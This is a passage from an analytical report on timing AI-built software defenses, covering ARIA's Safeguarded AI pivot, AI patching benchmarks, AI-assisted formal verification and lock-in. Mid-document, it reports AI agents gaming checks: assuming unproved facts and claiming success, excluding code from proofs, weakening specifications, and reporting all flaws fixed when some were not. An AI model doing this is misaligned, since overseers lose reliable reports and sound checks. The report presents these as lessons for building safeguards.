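Forethought doesn't think these problems rule out early work. The market may take a year or two to catch up, and a gain that lasts only that long can still be worth the effort if it comes during a critical period. An early gain can also compound, for example if a tool attracts users whose reports help improve it.

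These replies are only as reliable as the planner's forecast of when the critical period will come. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, but that isn't possible for a hospital system that takes five years to replace. Its other suggestions are more useful for longer projects. It favors work that companies have little reason to fund and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for living things to grow. It also prefers good datasets to software built for one model, since many kinds of model can learn from the same data.

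### The Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, had to decide in 2025 whether to pay for work that general AI might soon overtake. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program aimed to let people use powerful AI in places such as power grids without having to trust it. For a power grid, experts would use AI to help them write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable risk. A powerful AI in a secure facility would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that it met the specification. A "gatekeeper" would reject any plan that was too likely to break the specification.

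ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, offered £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the specialized AI. The nonprofit would take a copy of a leading general model and train it further for four jobs:

- writing mathematical models of real systems
- reasoning consistently from those models
- checking whether a plan was safe
- training controllers, with a safer backup for when the check failed

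Up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would then work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA considered obsolescence in its June call for full proposals. It asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do. They also had to predict their results over the two years, allowing for the progress general AI would make without them. ARIA had warned in its April call that it might choose nobody.

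ARIA chose none of the applicants. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November 28, program director David Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities "by default", which made a dedicated team look much less valuable. He already expected to reject every applicant when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. By his account, this happened close to the October 1 application deadline, so ARIA may have decided some weeks before it announced the change.

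There were other reasons for the cancellation too. The original program aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA also says on its program page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can run a powerful model without one. The cancelled work therefore lost value both because better tools arrived and because its planners had not foreseen how much conditions would change within two years.

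ARIA moved the £18 million into the program's mathematical tools and left the existing tool contracts unchanged. It let its first projects on physical systems finish, but dropped a planned second round and made cybersecurity the first application instead.

Ammann proposes open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The tools would include a common mathematical language for many kinds of system, and a database that can reject any change that lacks a valid proof. People would still have to examine the specifications, so the proposal also includes funding for ways to help them do that, and for research on how the people affected should agree on acceptable risks.

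The US defense research agency DARPA showed about a decade ago that software with such proofs could withstand sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter. But writing proofs for larger systems took too much effort, and Ammann hopes AI will change that. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. Eight weeks is about half of METR's latest doubling time, so these teams can change their plans much more easily than a team with a two-year award.

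The case shows that people who had designed a program around specialized AI changed their minds before the main work began. Because ARIA paid for proposals first, it had risked at most £1 million of a planned £19 million. The case can't show that the specialized AI would have failed, because nobody built it and it can't be compared with the general models of 2026.

The original schedule suggests that the specialized model would have been useful only briefly. The mathematical tools it was supposed to work with were due in August or September 2027, a few months before the program's end. General models would have had most of two years to catch up before the specialized one could do its full job.

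ARIA also gave up its plan for the nonprofit to set new standards of governance and security for developing powerful AI. Better general models don't replace an organization like that.

The tools could also become obsolete if a later model can write better ones in a week. Dalrymple, however, expects AI companies to use the tools to train their models in formal reasoning, and he thinks those models will make the tools more useful. If he is right, the tools will gain value as AI improves, but it is too early to tell.

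### General models that learned to repair software

Software repair has measurements that the ARIA case lacks. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven finalist teams built automated systems to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the final, tested two simpler tools, both using the same 2025 model, on 63 of these flaws. A small repair agent from the winning team's system correctly repaired 31. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, repaired 33 at about half the computing cost.

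Good specialized engineering still helped in 2025. Together, the full competition systems repaired 16 flaws that defeated both simpler tools, and most had a lower share of wrong patches. Experts found that 38 percent of the Claude Code patches that passed every automated test didn't properly fix the flaw. For the two highest-scoring competition systems, 16 and 21 percent of patches were wrong. Two other finalists did much worse than Claude Code. Fewer than a third of their patches were correct, largely because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to do extra checking, such as trying several attacks on each patch.

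By February 2026, much of that advantage had disappeared. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, which had won the competition, tested ten combinations of general agents and newer models on the same 63 flaws, using default settings and no special instructions. The best combination repaired about 45 flaws, and about 20 percent of its patches were wrong, close to the error rate of the best specialized systems a year earlier. Changing the model usually made more difference than changing the agent software.

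The comparison favors the general agents because they received an input that triggered each flaw, while the competition systems had to find the flaws themselves and handle dozens of jobs at once. But the improvement over the 2025 version of Claude Code may be larger than it looks, because that version had three runs at each flaw and the newer agents had one.

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared general and specialized designs more directly in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. They rebuilt three kinds of specialized repair system and tested them alongside Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 19 flaws in Java software from the competition. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, Claude Code repaired 16 flaws and the best specialized design repaired 13. Claude Code cost considerably more to run, and it reported all 19 flaws as repaired. The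 three-flaw difference is small, and the study relied on automated tests, which miss many bad patches.

Team Atlanta at first expected the opposite. When it planned to train its own models on past flaws and repairs, it wrote, "Specialization is always an advantage when possible." Its paper *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes the small model it later built, which only found the pieces of code that a larger model needed. Large programs exceeded the amount of text a model could read at once, and sending long passages was expensive. In one test, 18 of 20 patches compiled when the larger model was given two definitions, compared with only 5 of 20 without them.

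With the small model's help, a general model produced sound patches for 9 to 11 of 18 flaws, depending on the stage of training. In 2026, the team tested general agents that searched the code themselves. Nobody has run the two approaches on the same flaws, so the small model might still add something. Before those tests, it had already helped repair a real program, Wireshark, in a final that the team won. A short-lived tool can be worth building if it is needed before a better model arrives.

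### Where specialized tools still lead

Other results from 2026 favor specialized tools. *Prism* (2026) reports that a repair system that uses several cooperating teams of AI agents fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the same competition, a success rate 27 to 70 percentage points higher than those of competing systems. This doesn't contradict Team Atlanta's finding, because careful engineering can get more out of today's models and next year's general agent may still match the result without it. Such a system keeps more of its value if its builders can replace the models inside it.

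*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that security needs its own specialized models. In its tests, six leading general models wrongly flagged 10 to 50 percent of the sound code they checked for flaws, which is a serious burden on maintainers who are already overloaded. But a weakness in current models doesn't show that a specialized model will stay ahead as general models improve. The paper's supporting examples are specialized coding and finance models from 2021 to 2023, while the successful repair agents of 2026 ran on general models.

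*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports a more durable advantage. A model trained to sort documents into 51 agreed subcategories beat leading general models by 15 to 20 percentage points, mostly because it kept to the agreed list, whereas GPT-5 made up subcategories. A newer model may follow the list perfectly when told to, which would make the special training unnecessary. It would still need the list, because even a more capable model can't infer which 51 subcategories an organization has chosen.

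### A test for what ages fast

These cases suggest a test that a team can apply before it starts. Work that makes up for a current weakness of AI models loses its value quickly, because AI companies are trying to remove the same weakness. Work stays useful longer if it supplies something no model has, such as private facts, permission or an agreed goal. The table applies the test to the library team.

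| Work done in 2027 | What it supplies | Likely value once a stronger model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that prevent one model's usual mistakes | A remedy for a weakness | Little |
| A helper that finds relevant code | A remedy for a weakness | Little, once models search well |
| A collection of attacks that worked on the library | Facts about the library | High, since any model's repair needs checking |
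| A private list of products that contain the library | Facts that no model has | High, if someone keeps it up to date |
| A hospital's agreement to install updates every month | Permission | High, until the agreement ends |
| A decision on which old features the library must keep | An agreed goal | High, until users' needs change |

Collecting facts from public documents by hand today is probably a waste, because a later model can do it in minutes. Facts that exist only in people's heads take longer to get. ARIA says one of its projects that continued after the change of plan had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. A better model could reanalyze those interviews, but it couldn't have produced them without taking up the same people's time.

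Some work falls on both sides of the test. The extra checks in the competition systems made up for a weakness, since a perfect model would need none, but they also supplied evidence from outside the model. That evidence was still needed in February 2026, when about a fifth of the best general agent's patches were wrong. Checks will probably outlast tools that help a model produce the answer, because people want evidence about a stronger model's work too.

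A project that fails the test may still be worth building, because it may save more than it costs before stronger AI makes it unnecessary. Suppose a repair tool would save the library team $10,000 a month, and there is a 10 percent chance each month that a general model makes it unnecessary. Once in use, the tool would last ten months on average and save $100,000. If it costs $50,000 and takes three months to build, there is a 73 percent chance it will still be useful when it is ready, so its expected saving is $73,000 and the team should build it. If it takes nine months, the chance falls to 39 percent and the expected saving to $39,000, which is less than the tool costs.

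## What can be prepared now so that stronger AI can build the defense later?

A team that waits for stronger AI to build a defense can meanwhile gather what no model will supply, such as private facts, permissions and agreed goals. Forethought recommends assembling datasets, writing tests that measure how well an AI does a task, and removing obstacles that would delay adoption.

If the library team postpones its rewrite until January 2028 but completes the four months of early fixed steps during 2027, the new library will be in use by July 2028 instead of November. The team can also collect data, build tests and write a specification, which should make the AI's work easier to check.

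### Data that models lack

Data is worth collecting now if a later AI couldn't work it out or find it in public. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give an example in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. At MIT, they used AI agents to prove that xv6, a small teaching operating system, behaves correctly. The proofs relied on a mathematical model of the computer, which they checked by running 77 tests on three reference systems, including an emulator and a real chip. They found 35 differences. For example, the model assumed that a disk handles requests in order, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them, which reasoning alone would not have revealed.

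The library team could likewise record how its oldest supported devices behave. It could also save its working notes, as Forethought suggests. Records are easy to lose, and no later model can recover them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich lost the transcripts of about 9 percent of their AI sessions because the software deletes them after 30 days by default.

Notes written for one model can help another. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using AI agents to write and verify security software at a German company. The agents kept a file of instructions and, after each project, added what they had learned. When Philipp switched from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, he saw no change in quality. But some of those instructions probably make up for weaknesses of current models and will become unnecessary.

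A team can test whether its data is useful by giving a current model the same task with and without the data, and repeating the comparison when a new model comes out. If the data stops making a difference, the team can stop collecting it.

### Tests that score success automatically

With a good automatic test, a team can let a model make a thousand attempts and look only at those that pass. Forethought adds that a test gives AI developers a target they can sometimes train a model on directly.

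AI agents also get around tests. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove part of its code told the proof software to assume the missing facts, then reported success. After he banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents changed the operating system and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. A team should therefore keep its tests where the model can't edit them and have a person review any exceptions.

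Tests can also cover too little. Philipp's agents wrote an encryption program that comes in several sizes, and one step was correct only for the smallest. The program passed every test at that size and failed only when he tested the larger ones. The library team can measure how much its tests miss by planting known flaws in a copy of its code and counting how many the tests catch.

Some important properties have no ready-made test. For example, a program can give the right answers and still leak a secret key through the time it takes to run. Philipp combined two timing tools into a check that the agents had to pass. Such a check takes work to build now, but any later model can use it.

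### Specifications and formal verification

Formal verification, the approach behind ARIA's new tools, covers every possible input to a program, while even a very good test covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A person or an AI proves that the program meets a mathematical specification, and a proof checker confirms every step.

Proving software correct used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program that controls a computer's memory and hardware). Its developers completed the first proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof covered 7,500 lines of code and was 200,000 lines long, all written by hand. The project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and much new research, and the developers thought a second attempt would take less than ten. Verification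 found 144 bugs, compared with 16 found earlier by testing and use.

AI has made proofs much cheaper. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported an AI system that could prove from scratch some of the seL4 theorems, which made up 36 percent of the proof lines in the test. By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a complete proof of xv6, which has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, or about seven person-months if both researchers worked on it full-time. It cost under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rental of some computers.

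Smaller projects take even less work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a programmer's experiment with a decoder for Zstandard, a format for compressed files. He wrote down four properties that one of the decoder's tables must have, and several AI models could prove them in about 20 minutes.

| Project | What the proof covers | Human effort | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
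| Trustworthy Systems, seL4 | 7,500 lines of a kernel | About 25 person-years for the whole project | None |
| Philipp, three security modules | Mainly that certain errors can't occur while the code runs | 16 hours of supervision | €150 |
| ImperialViolet, part of a decoder | Four properties of one table | Writing the properties | Part of a $20 monthly plan |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich, xv6 | The kernel and several small programs | Two researchers over 102 days | Under $3,000 |

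These projects proved different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of the savings. Philipp estimates that AI made his work 20 to 40 times cheaper, but he bases this on one comparison with a junior developer. The xv6 proof doesn't cover whether one program can spy on another. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will respond, since it only limits what the system can print if it does.

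AI also reduces the work of keeping a proof up to date, so a defense that needs regular updates can stay verified. When the seL4 developers changed a basic feature that affected less than 5 percent of the code, they needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6 26 times, and an AI agent typically repaired the proof in 35 minutes. Most of those changes were much simpler than the seL4 one, but even the hardest took only about 12 hours.

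The researchers still had to do the design. The agents were good at proofs but bad at choosing the right concepts. At first, they tried to verify the file system by reasoning about raw disk contents instead of files and folders. Several times, an agent worked for days without making progress, until the researchers stopped it and gave it a more precise goal. A stronger model may need less of this help.

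### Proved but unsafe

Once a checker has accepted a proof, someone still has to read the specification, but not the proof itself. The xv6 proof is 1.6 million lines long. To understand its main theorem, a reader needs about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line official description of the processor. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI turned mathematical arguments into checked proofs for about $140 each, and human reviewers concentrated on whether the formal statements matched the originals.

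If the specification is wrong or incomplete, a correct proof can give people false confidence. One of Philipp's agents wrote a program for secure connections that combined the inputs to an encryption key in the wrong order. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order. He found the mistake when the program couldn't exchange encrypted messages with existing software.

Other mistakes could stay hidden until they did harm. A theorem in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project was supposed to show that files survive a power failure. It assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about files users had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of the problem and fixed it only after asking whether the project was finished.

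Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, a programmer published a false proof that exploited a flaw in the checker for Lean, a widely used language for writing programs and proofs. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes the official account, the developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another Lean bug, which let a few lines pass as a proof of that famously difficult theorem. Lean has several independent checkers, and running a proof through more than one reduces the risk of accepting a false proof.

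A team can test its specification by looking for a bad program that would satisfy it. It can also ask a current model to attempt the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this with rough specifications. They expected the attempts to fail, but where each one failed showed them what they had overlooked. This is a good reason to use today's AI even if a later model will do the final work.

### A file parser from start to finish

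A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out what it contains. Attackers often target parsers because they can send a parser any file they like. Wallach (2026) suggests in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that hand-written parsers may account for 80 percent of known flaws in software written in C and C++, two older languages that let programs misuse memory.

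A recent project shows what a specification for a parser needs to include. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a common library for compressing files, in Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 sessions with Claude over two months. For any data smaller than a gigabyte, the agents proved that:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only files that the program compressed itself, and a stranger can send a file that was made some other way.

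*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the new library with 105 million automated trials. The trials found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found a serious one in Lean's supporting software, which the proof had assumed was correct. A 156-byte file also crashed the program. The file listed an enormous size for its contents, so the program tried to reserve more memory than the computer had. This flaw was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification.

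Suppose the library team has a parser that unpacks archives from strangers. During 2027, it could write down these rules:

- A damaged or hostile file produces an error message and never a crash.
- The parser compares any size claimed in a file with the file's real length before it reserves memory.
- The unpacked contents never exceed one gigabyte.
- The parser never writes outside the folder that the user chose.
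- Every file in the team's sample collection unpacks as it does today.
- Unpacking takes no more than twice as long as it does now.

The team would also collect the samples, including odd files from old devices and examples of past attacks. It would keep some samples secret for the final test.

In January 2028, a stronger model turns the first four rules into formal statements and writes a new parser with a proof that it satisfies them. The model uses the sample files to test the parser's compatibility and speed. Speed needs its own rule because a proof of correctness doesn't cover it. For example, the Zstandard decoder that ImperialViolet describes was ten times slower than the standard program.

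At the end, people compare the formal statements with the original rules, and a proof checker lists any assumptions that remain. The team then runs the complete program, including the parts outside the proof, on the secret files and millions of randomly damaged ones. The second rule would have prevented the 156-byte file from crashing the program if the proof had covered the archive reader. Only a test of the complete program was likely to find the error in Lean's supporting software.

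### The Great Refactor and TRACTOR

The largest public proposal of this kind is *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It calls for a nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code from C and C++ to Rust before 2030. Rust prevents most memory errors, which account for about 70 percent of flaws in C and C++ code. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, with the US government paying half to three-quarters.

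The plan comes to $1 per line of code. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 per line, so the plan works only if AI makes the job about a thousand times cheaper.

IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit one flaw in 200, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Preventing a flaw would then save $27,000 on average, so the project would have to prevent about 74,000 flaws to save $2 billion. The assumed exploitation rate is close to the two in 442 that VulnCheck found among flaws attributed to Anthropic. If the true rate were a tenth as high, the project would save about $400 million, still more than it costs.

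Much of the plan is preparation. The nonprofit would choose libraries that already have good tests, build a system to check that old and new code behave alike, and work with maintainers to get the new versions adopted. IFP advises against spending much on elaborate translation tools because it expects general AI to become good enough to translate the code without them.

The project still seemed to lack funding when IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, wrote about it. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of that article, lists raising the $100 million among the remaining challenges. It also says that supervised AI could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines.

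AI has since done much larger jobs. In 2026, the founder of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI to rewrite it in Rust from Zig, another language that doesn't prevent memory errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Bun is downloaded 22 million times a month. According to a headline from The Stack, listed alongside Fields' *The Rust hype is becoming deafening*, the rewrite took 11 days and cost $165,000. For about a million lines, that is about 17 cents a line, well under IFP's budget, though the figure may leave out the time people spent checking the code.

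The new version wasn't entirely safe. *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* describes a memory error that a separate checking tool found in the translated code. The developers fixed it by marking the function involved as unsafe, so programmers, rather than Rust, must make sure that about 70 places in the code use it correctly.

Microsoft similarly wants one engineer to move a million lines of code in a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls this dangerously naive and warns that company boards may put off improving old software while they wait for such an engineer. Bun shows that the speed is possible, but its founder knew the code and could decide to replace it. A volunteer maintaining a 20-year-old library may have few tests and no say over the products that use it.

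DARPA's TRACTOR program is working on the same problem. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of automatic translation as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Six teams began work in June 2025, and one received $5 million, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Most of the publicly described approaches combine AI with older methods of analyzing code. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, for example, describes one tool that translates code in small steps and another that checks the result. In early 2026, Wallach, the program's manager, thought it was too soon to tell which team was doing best.

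Wallach also asked whether TRACTOR was still necessary now that general AI models translate so well. He answered that showing two programs are equivalent is harder than translating one into the other, and that teams won't abandon their old code without that evidence. This suggests that TRACTOR's tests may stay useful longer than its translation tools. A separate group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs and publishes the tests, so anyone can use them to judge a later model.

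### Permissions and institutions

Teams can agree now on who may change what and which checks are enough to accept a change, because a finished defense is of little use if nobody is allowed to install it. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in one file, their agents sometimes weakened a specification to make the proof easier. The researchers then put them in separate files and told the agents which ones they could edit. An automatic system also rechecked the whole project continuously, so the researchers didn't have to review each proof.

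Large organizations need similar arrangements, and theirs take longer. A hospital or government agency may have to approve an AI tool before giving it access to private code or data. If approval takes nine months and applies to only one model, the organization will always use models at least nine months old. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows almost sixfold over those nine months. The organization could avoid much of this delay by approving a secure system in which it can replace the model, along with a set of tests that each new model must pass.

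IFP wants US agencies to favor memory-safe software when they buy, which would give companies a reason to adopt translated libraries. Safety-critical industries also need approved programming tools. Wallach notes that several companies sell versions of Rust qualified for use in cars, and that versions for aircraft, trains and spacecraft are planned. So a carmaker can start preparing now, but an aircraft maker may have to wait for an approved tool, no matter how good the AI is.

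Governments can be slow to start even projects they support. Wallach proposed the idea behind TRACTOR in December 2022, and work began 30 months later. With the same delay, a program proposed today would start in June 2029.

Forethought recommends helping important institutions get ready to adopt AI before they urgently need it. In separate work at Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than industry. If the gap grows, agencies may be unable to keep up with a fast-moving danger, or may rush to adopt tools they don't understand.

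An organization can measure its readiness with a drill. The library team could send out a small, harmless update and count the days until half of the devices have installed it. If that takes eight months, the team has found a problem that a better model won't solve, while there is still time to work on it.

### Could later AI do the preparation too?

A stronger model might write its own specifications and collect its own data, which would make much of this preparation a waste. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) already provides some evidence for this, describing an automated system that studies a program, writes specifications for it and proves them, with almost no human work. On three real projects, the system produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in the software that flies a drone.

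The xv6 project also suggests that people don't need to write most specifications themselves. Agents wrote many of the specifications for individual functions, and the researchers didn't have to check each one closely, because any error that mattered would make the proof of the main theorem fail. A later model could probably also work out what old code does and turn a published standard into formal rules, so the library team shouldn't spend 2027 doing that by hand.

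But a model can't discover what people want if they haven't decided. Wallach gives the example of a short C program that greets the user by name and can crash if no name is given. One translation keeps the crash, and another prints a greeting with the name left blank. The right choice depends on what the program's users need, which can't be determined by studying the code.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich faced a harder choice about how the kernel of xv6, a teaching system, should print error messages. It had printed them without waiting its turn, so that students could see them even when their changes had broken everything else, but this could occasionally garble or lose output. They made the kernel wait its turn, which suits a verified system but might frustrate a student trying to find a bug. A model could have explained both options, but somebody still had to decide whether to put students or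 verification first.

Better AI could speed up these decisions by drafting options, finding contradictions and showing the consequences of each choice. It would help less when people want different things. If a hospital needs the library to keep opening files from a 15-year-old scanner, and a bank wants that feature removed because it is risky, the team can start negotiating now. The team can leave the model that writes the code to state the agreement formally.

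## What do early deployments teach, and when do they lock in a poor design?

Preparation can't uncover every obstacle. The library team could write an excellent specification and still not know that its repair tool fills the disk on large projects, that a hospital's lawyers must approve every scan, or that maintainers distrust patches from strangers. People discover these problems by using the tool, a process economists call learning by doing. A team that waits for a better model learns none of this, so if it starts in 2028, it may meet the same obstacles a year later.

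But early use can also lock in a tool's flaws, making them impractical to fix even when its makers know exactly what they are.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to August 2025, is the largest public trial of AI repair so far. Researchers have since used its planted flaws to compare repair tools. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits. According to *SoK*, a correct patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw only two, because a patch saves developers more work. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score.

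In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 flaws (37 percent of the total) and patched 15 (25 percent), according to DARPA (2024). The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these and 11 patches, and *SoK* later reported 25 flaws.

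DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof, a patch or a verdict on someone else's bug report, so one flaw could account for many tasks and cost more than $152. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup* allows a better estimate for a single system. Buttercup came second and found 28 flaws at $181 per point. Its 219 points therefore cost about $40,000, or $1,400 per flaw found. None of these figures includes the two years of engineering or the $29.5 million that DARPA set aside for prizes.

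### What broke in use

Many of the failures in the final had little to do with how well the AI understood code. Buttercup stopped working after the third of seven phases, and the third-place system stopped after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. The network tool Wireshark came with 47 test programs of 455 megabytes each, enough to exhaust some systems' disks or memory. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and on Wireshark it spent most of that time compiling the program. *SoK* estimates that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

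A stronger model might write more reliable software, but somebody would still have to run it at full scale to discover problems such as Wireshark filling the disk. The organizers held three unscored practice rounds for this reason, and both they and the teams fixed problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final. The semifinal had accepted patches only for flaws that a system had found itself, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organizers changed the rules afterward.

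After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in software that people use. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw in prizes alone. The teams had to change their systems to produce reports that people could read and to handle a wider range of inputs than the contest had used.

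Getting permission to deploy the software turned out to be harder than getting it to work. Theori, the third-place team, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that red tape had been the biggest limitation. Some organizations wanted the help but couldn't get approval, while others didn't see how an AI system would fit into their work or thought their own staff were sufficient.

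In *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), project manager Jeff Diecks says that some open-source maintainers found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting an AI-written patch. The group advised teams to open an issue first, explain how the system found the flaw, and attach the patch as a suggestion. The teams probably didn't need a deployment to learn this. The foundation had been warning the organizers for two years not to make maintainers' lives harder, and any team could have asked a few maintainers what they wanted.

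### Which parts are still in use?

The rules required prizewinners to release their systems as open source, and all seven finalists did, but few outsiders could run them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code in *OSS-CRS* and found that every system depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Some teams had added versions that run on one computer, but no system let researchers combine one of its parts with a part from another system. By May 2026, two of the seven projects were archived, three showed no activity and two were active, according to slides by Chin (2026), in *OSS-CRS*.

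Chin and colleagues, most of them members of Team Atlanta, built a common framework that runs such systems on a single machine. They moved three of Atlantis's flaw-finding components into it, each in one to just over four person-days. They dropped some auxiliary tools, including one that had contributed only 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results, and kept the main search methods almost unchanged. With an AI budget of $50 per project, the components found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in April (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

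The repair components have aged much worse. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the top three contest systems new models and compared them with general coding agents on 213 flaws. A patch counted only if it stopped many variations of the attack and left the program's normal behavior unchanged.

| System | Model | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% |
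| Claude Code, a general agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, first in the contest | Both of the above | 48.4% |
| Buttercup, second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% |
| Theori's RoboDuck, third | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% |

Atlantis did worse than the general agents even though it could spend up to four times as much per flaw. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to steps its designers added to help weaker models. One of its repair agents can change only a single function per patch, and another has to rewrite the whole patch from a template at every attempt. These rules compensated for the poor planning of early 2025 models, but they hinder better ones. In Buttercup, the part that looks up relevant code failed on nearly a quarter of the flaws, so the system produced no patch for them.

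This test shows that installing a newer model isn't always enough to update an old system, because the surrounding steps can still reflect the old model's weaknesses. But the test covers only repair, in two programming languages, and every system received an input that triggered the flaw. It doesn't show that a general agent could run unattended for six days.

Team Atlanta has since moved to general agents for repair. It also built a selector that compares patches from several agents and picks the one most likely to be correct. The selector nearly always matched or beat the best single agent, and three agents worked about as well as ten. The contest's 63 flaws are still useful because the team used them to measure the agents that replaced its own.

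### How an early lead can make the worse technology win

Replacing the contest's repair agents was easy because hardly anyone depended on them. Other defenses become more valuable as more people use them, which makes them much harder to replace. Arthur (1989) modeled this effect, which economists call increasing returns, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. For example, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use the same gauge (EH.net, *path dependence*).

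Suppose hospitals choose between two systems for installing security updates, one designed in 2027 and a better one designed in 2028. Each hospital buys once. If no other hospital uses either system, the older one is worth 5 points to a buyer and the newer one is worth 8. Each earlier user of a system adds 1 point to its value, because hospitals share trained staff and tested updates.

If two hospitals have bought the older system before the newer one appears, the third would get 7 points from the older system and 8 from the newer, so it buys the newer one. Every later hospital does the same. If four have bought the older system, the fifth would get 9 points from it and 8 from the newer one, so it buys the older one, and the gap widens with each purchase. The twentieth hospital then gets 24 points, although it would have got 27 if all 20 had chosen the newer system. This happens even though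 each hospital makes the best choice available given the earlier purchases.

The table shows how quickly this becomes expensive to reverse. The last column adds up the smallest subsidies that would persuade each new hospital in turn to buy the newer system, until the two systems are equally attractive.

| Hospitals already using the older system | Older system's value to the next hospital | Newer system's value | Total subsidy needed |
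|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 8 | None |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 point |
| 10 | 15 | 8 | 28 points |
| 20 | 25 | 8 | 153 points |

Doubling the number of early users from 10 to 20 makes the correction more than five times as expensive. This is why Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to displace an established technology. In his model, small random events give one technology a lead, even if it didn't arrive first, and increasing returns enlarge that lead. Buyers' expectations can add to the problem, since a hospital that expects others to choose the older system has a reason to choose it too.

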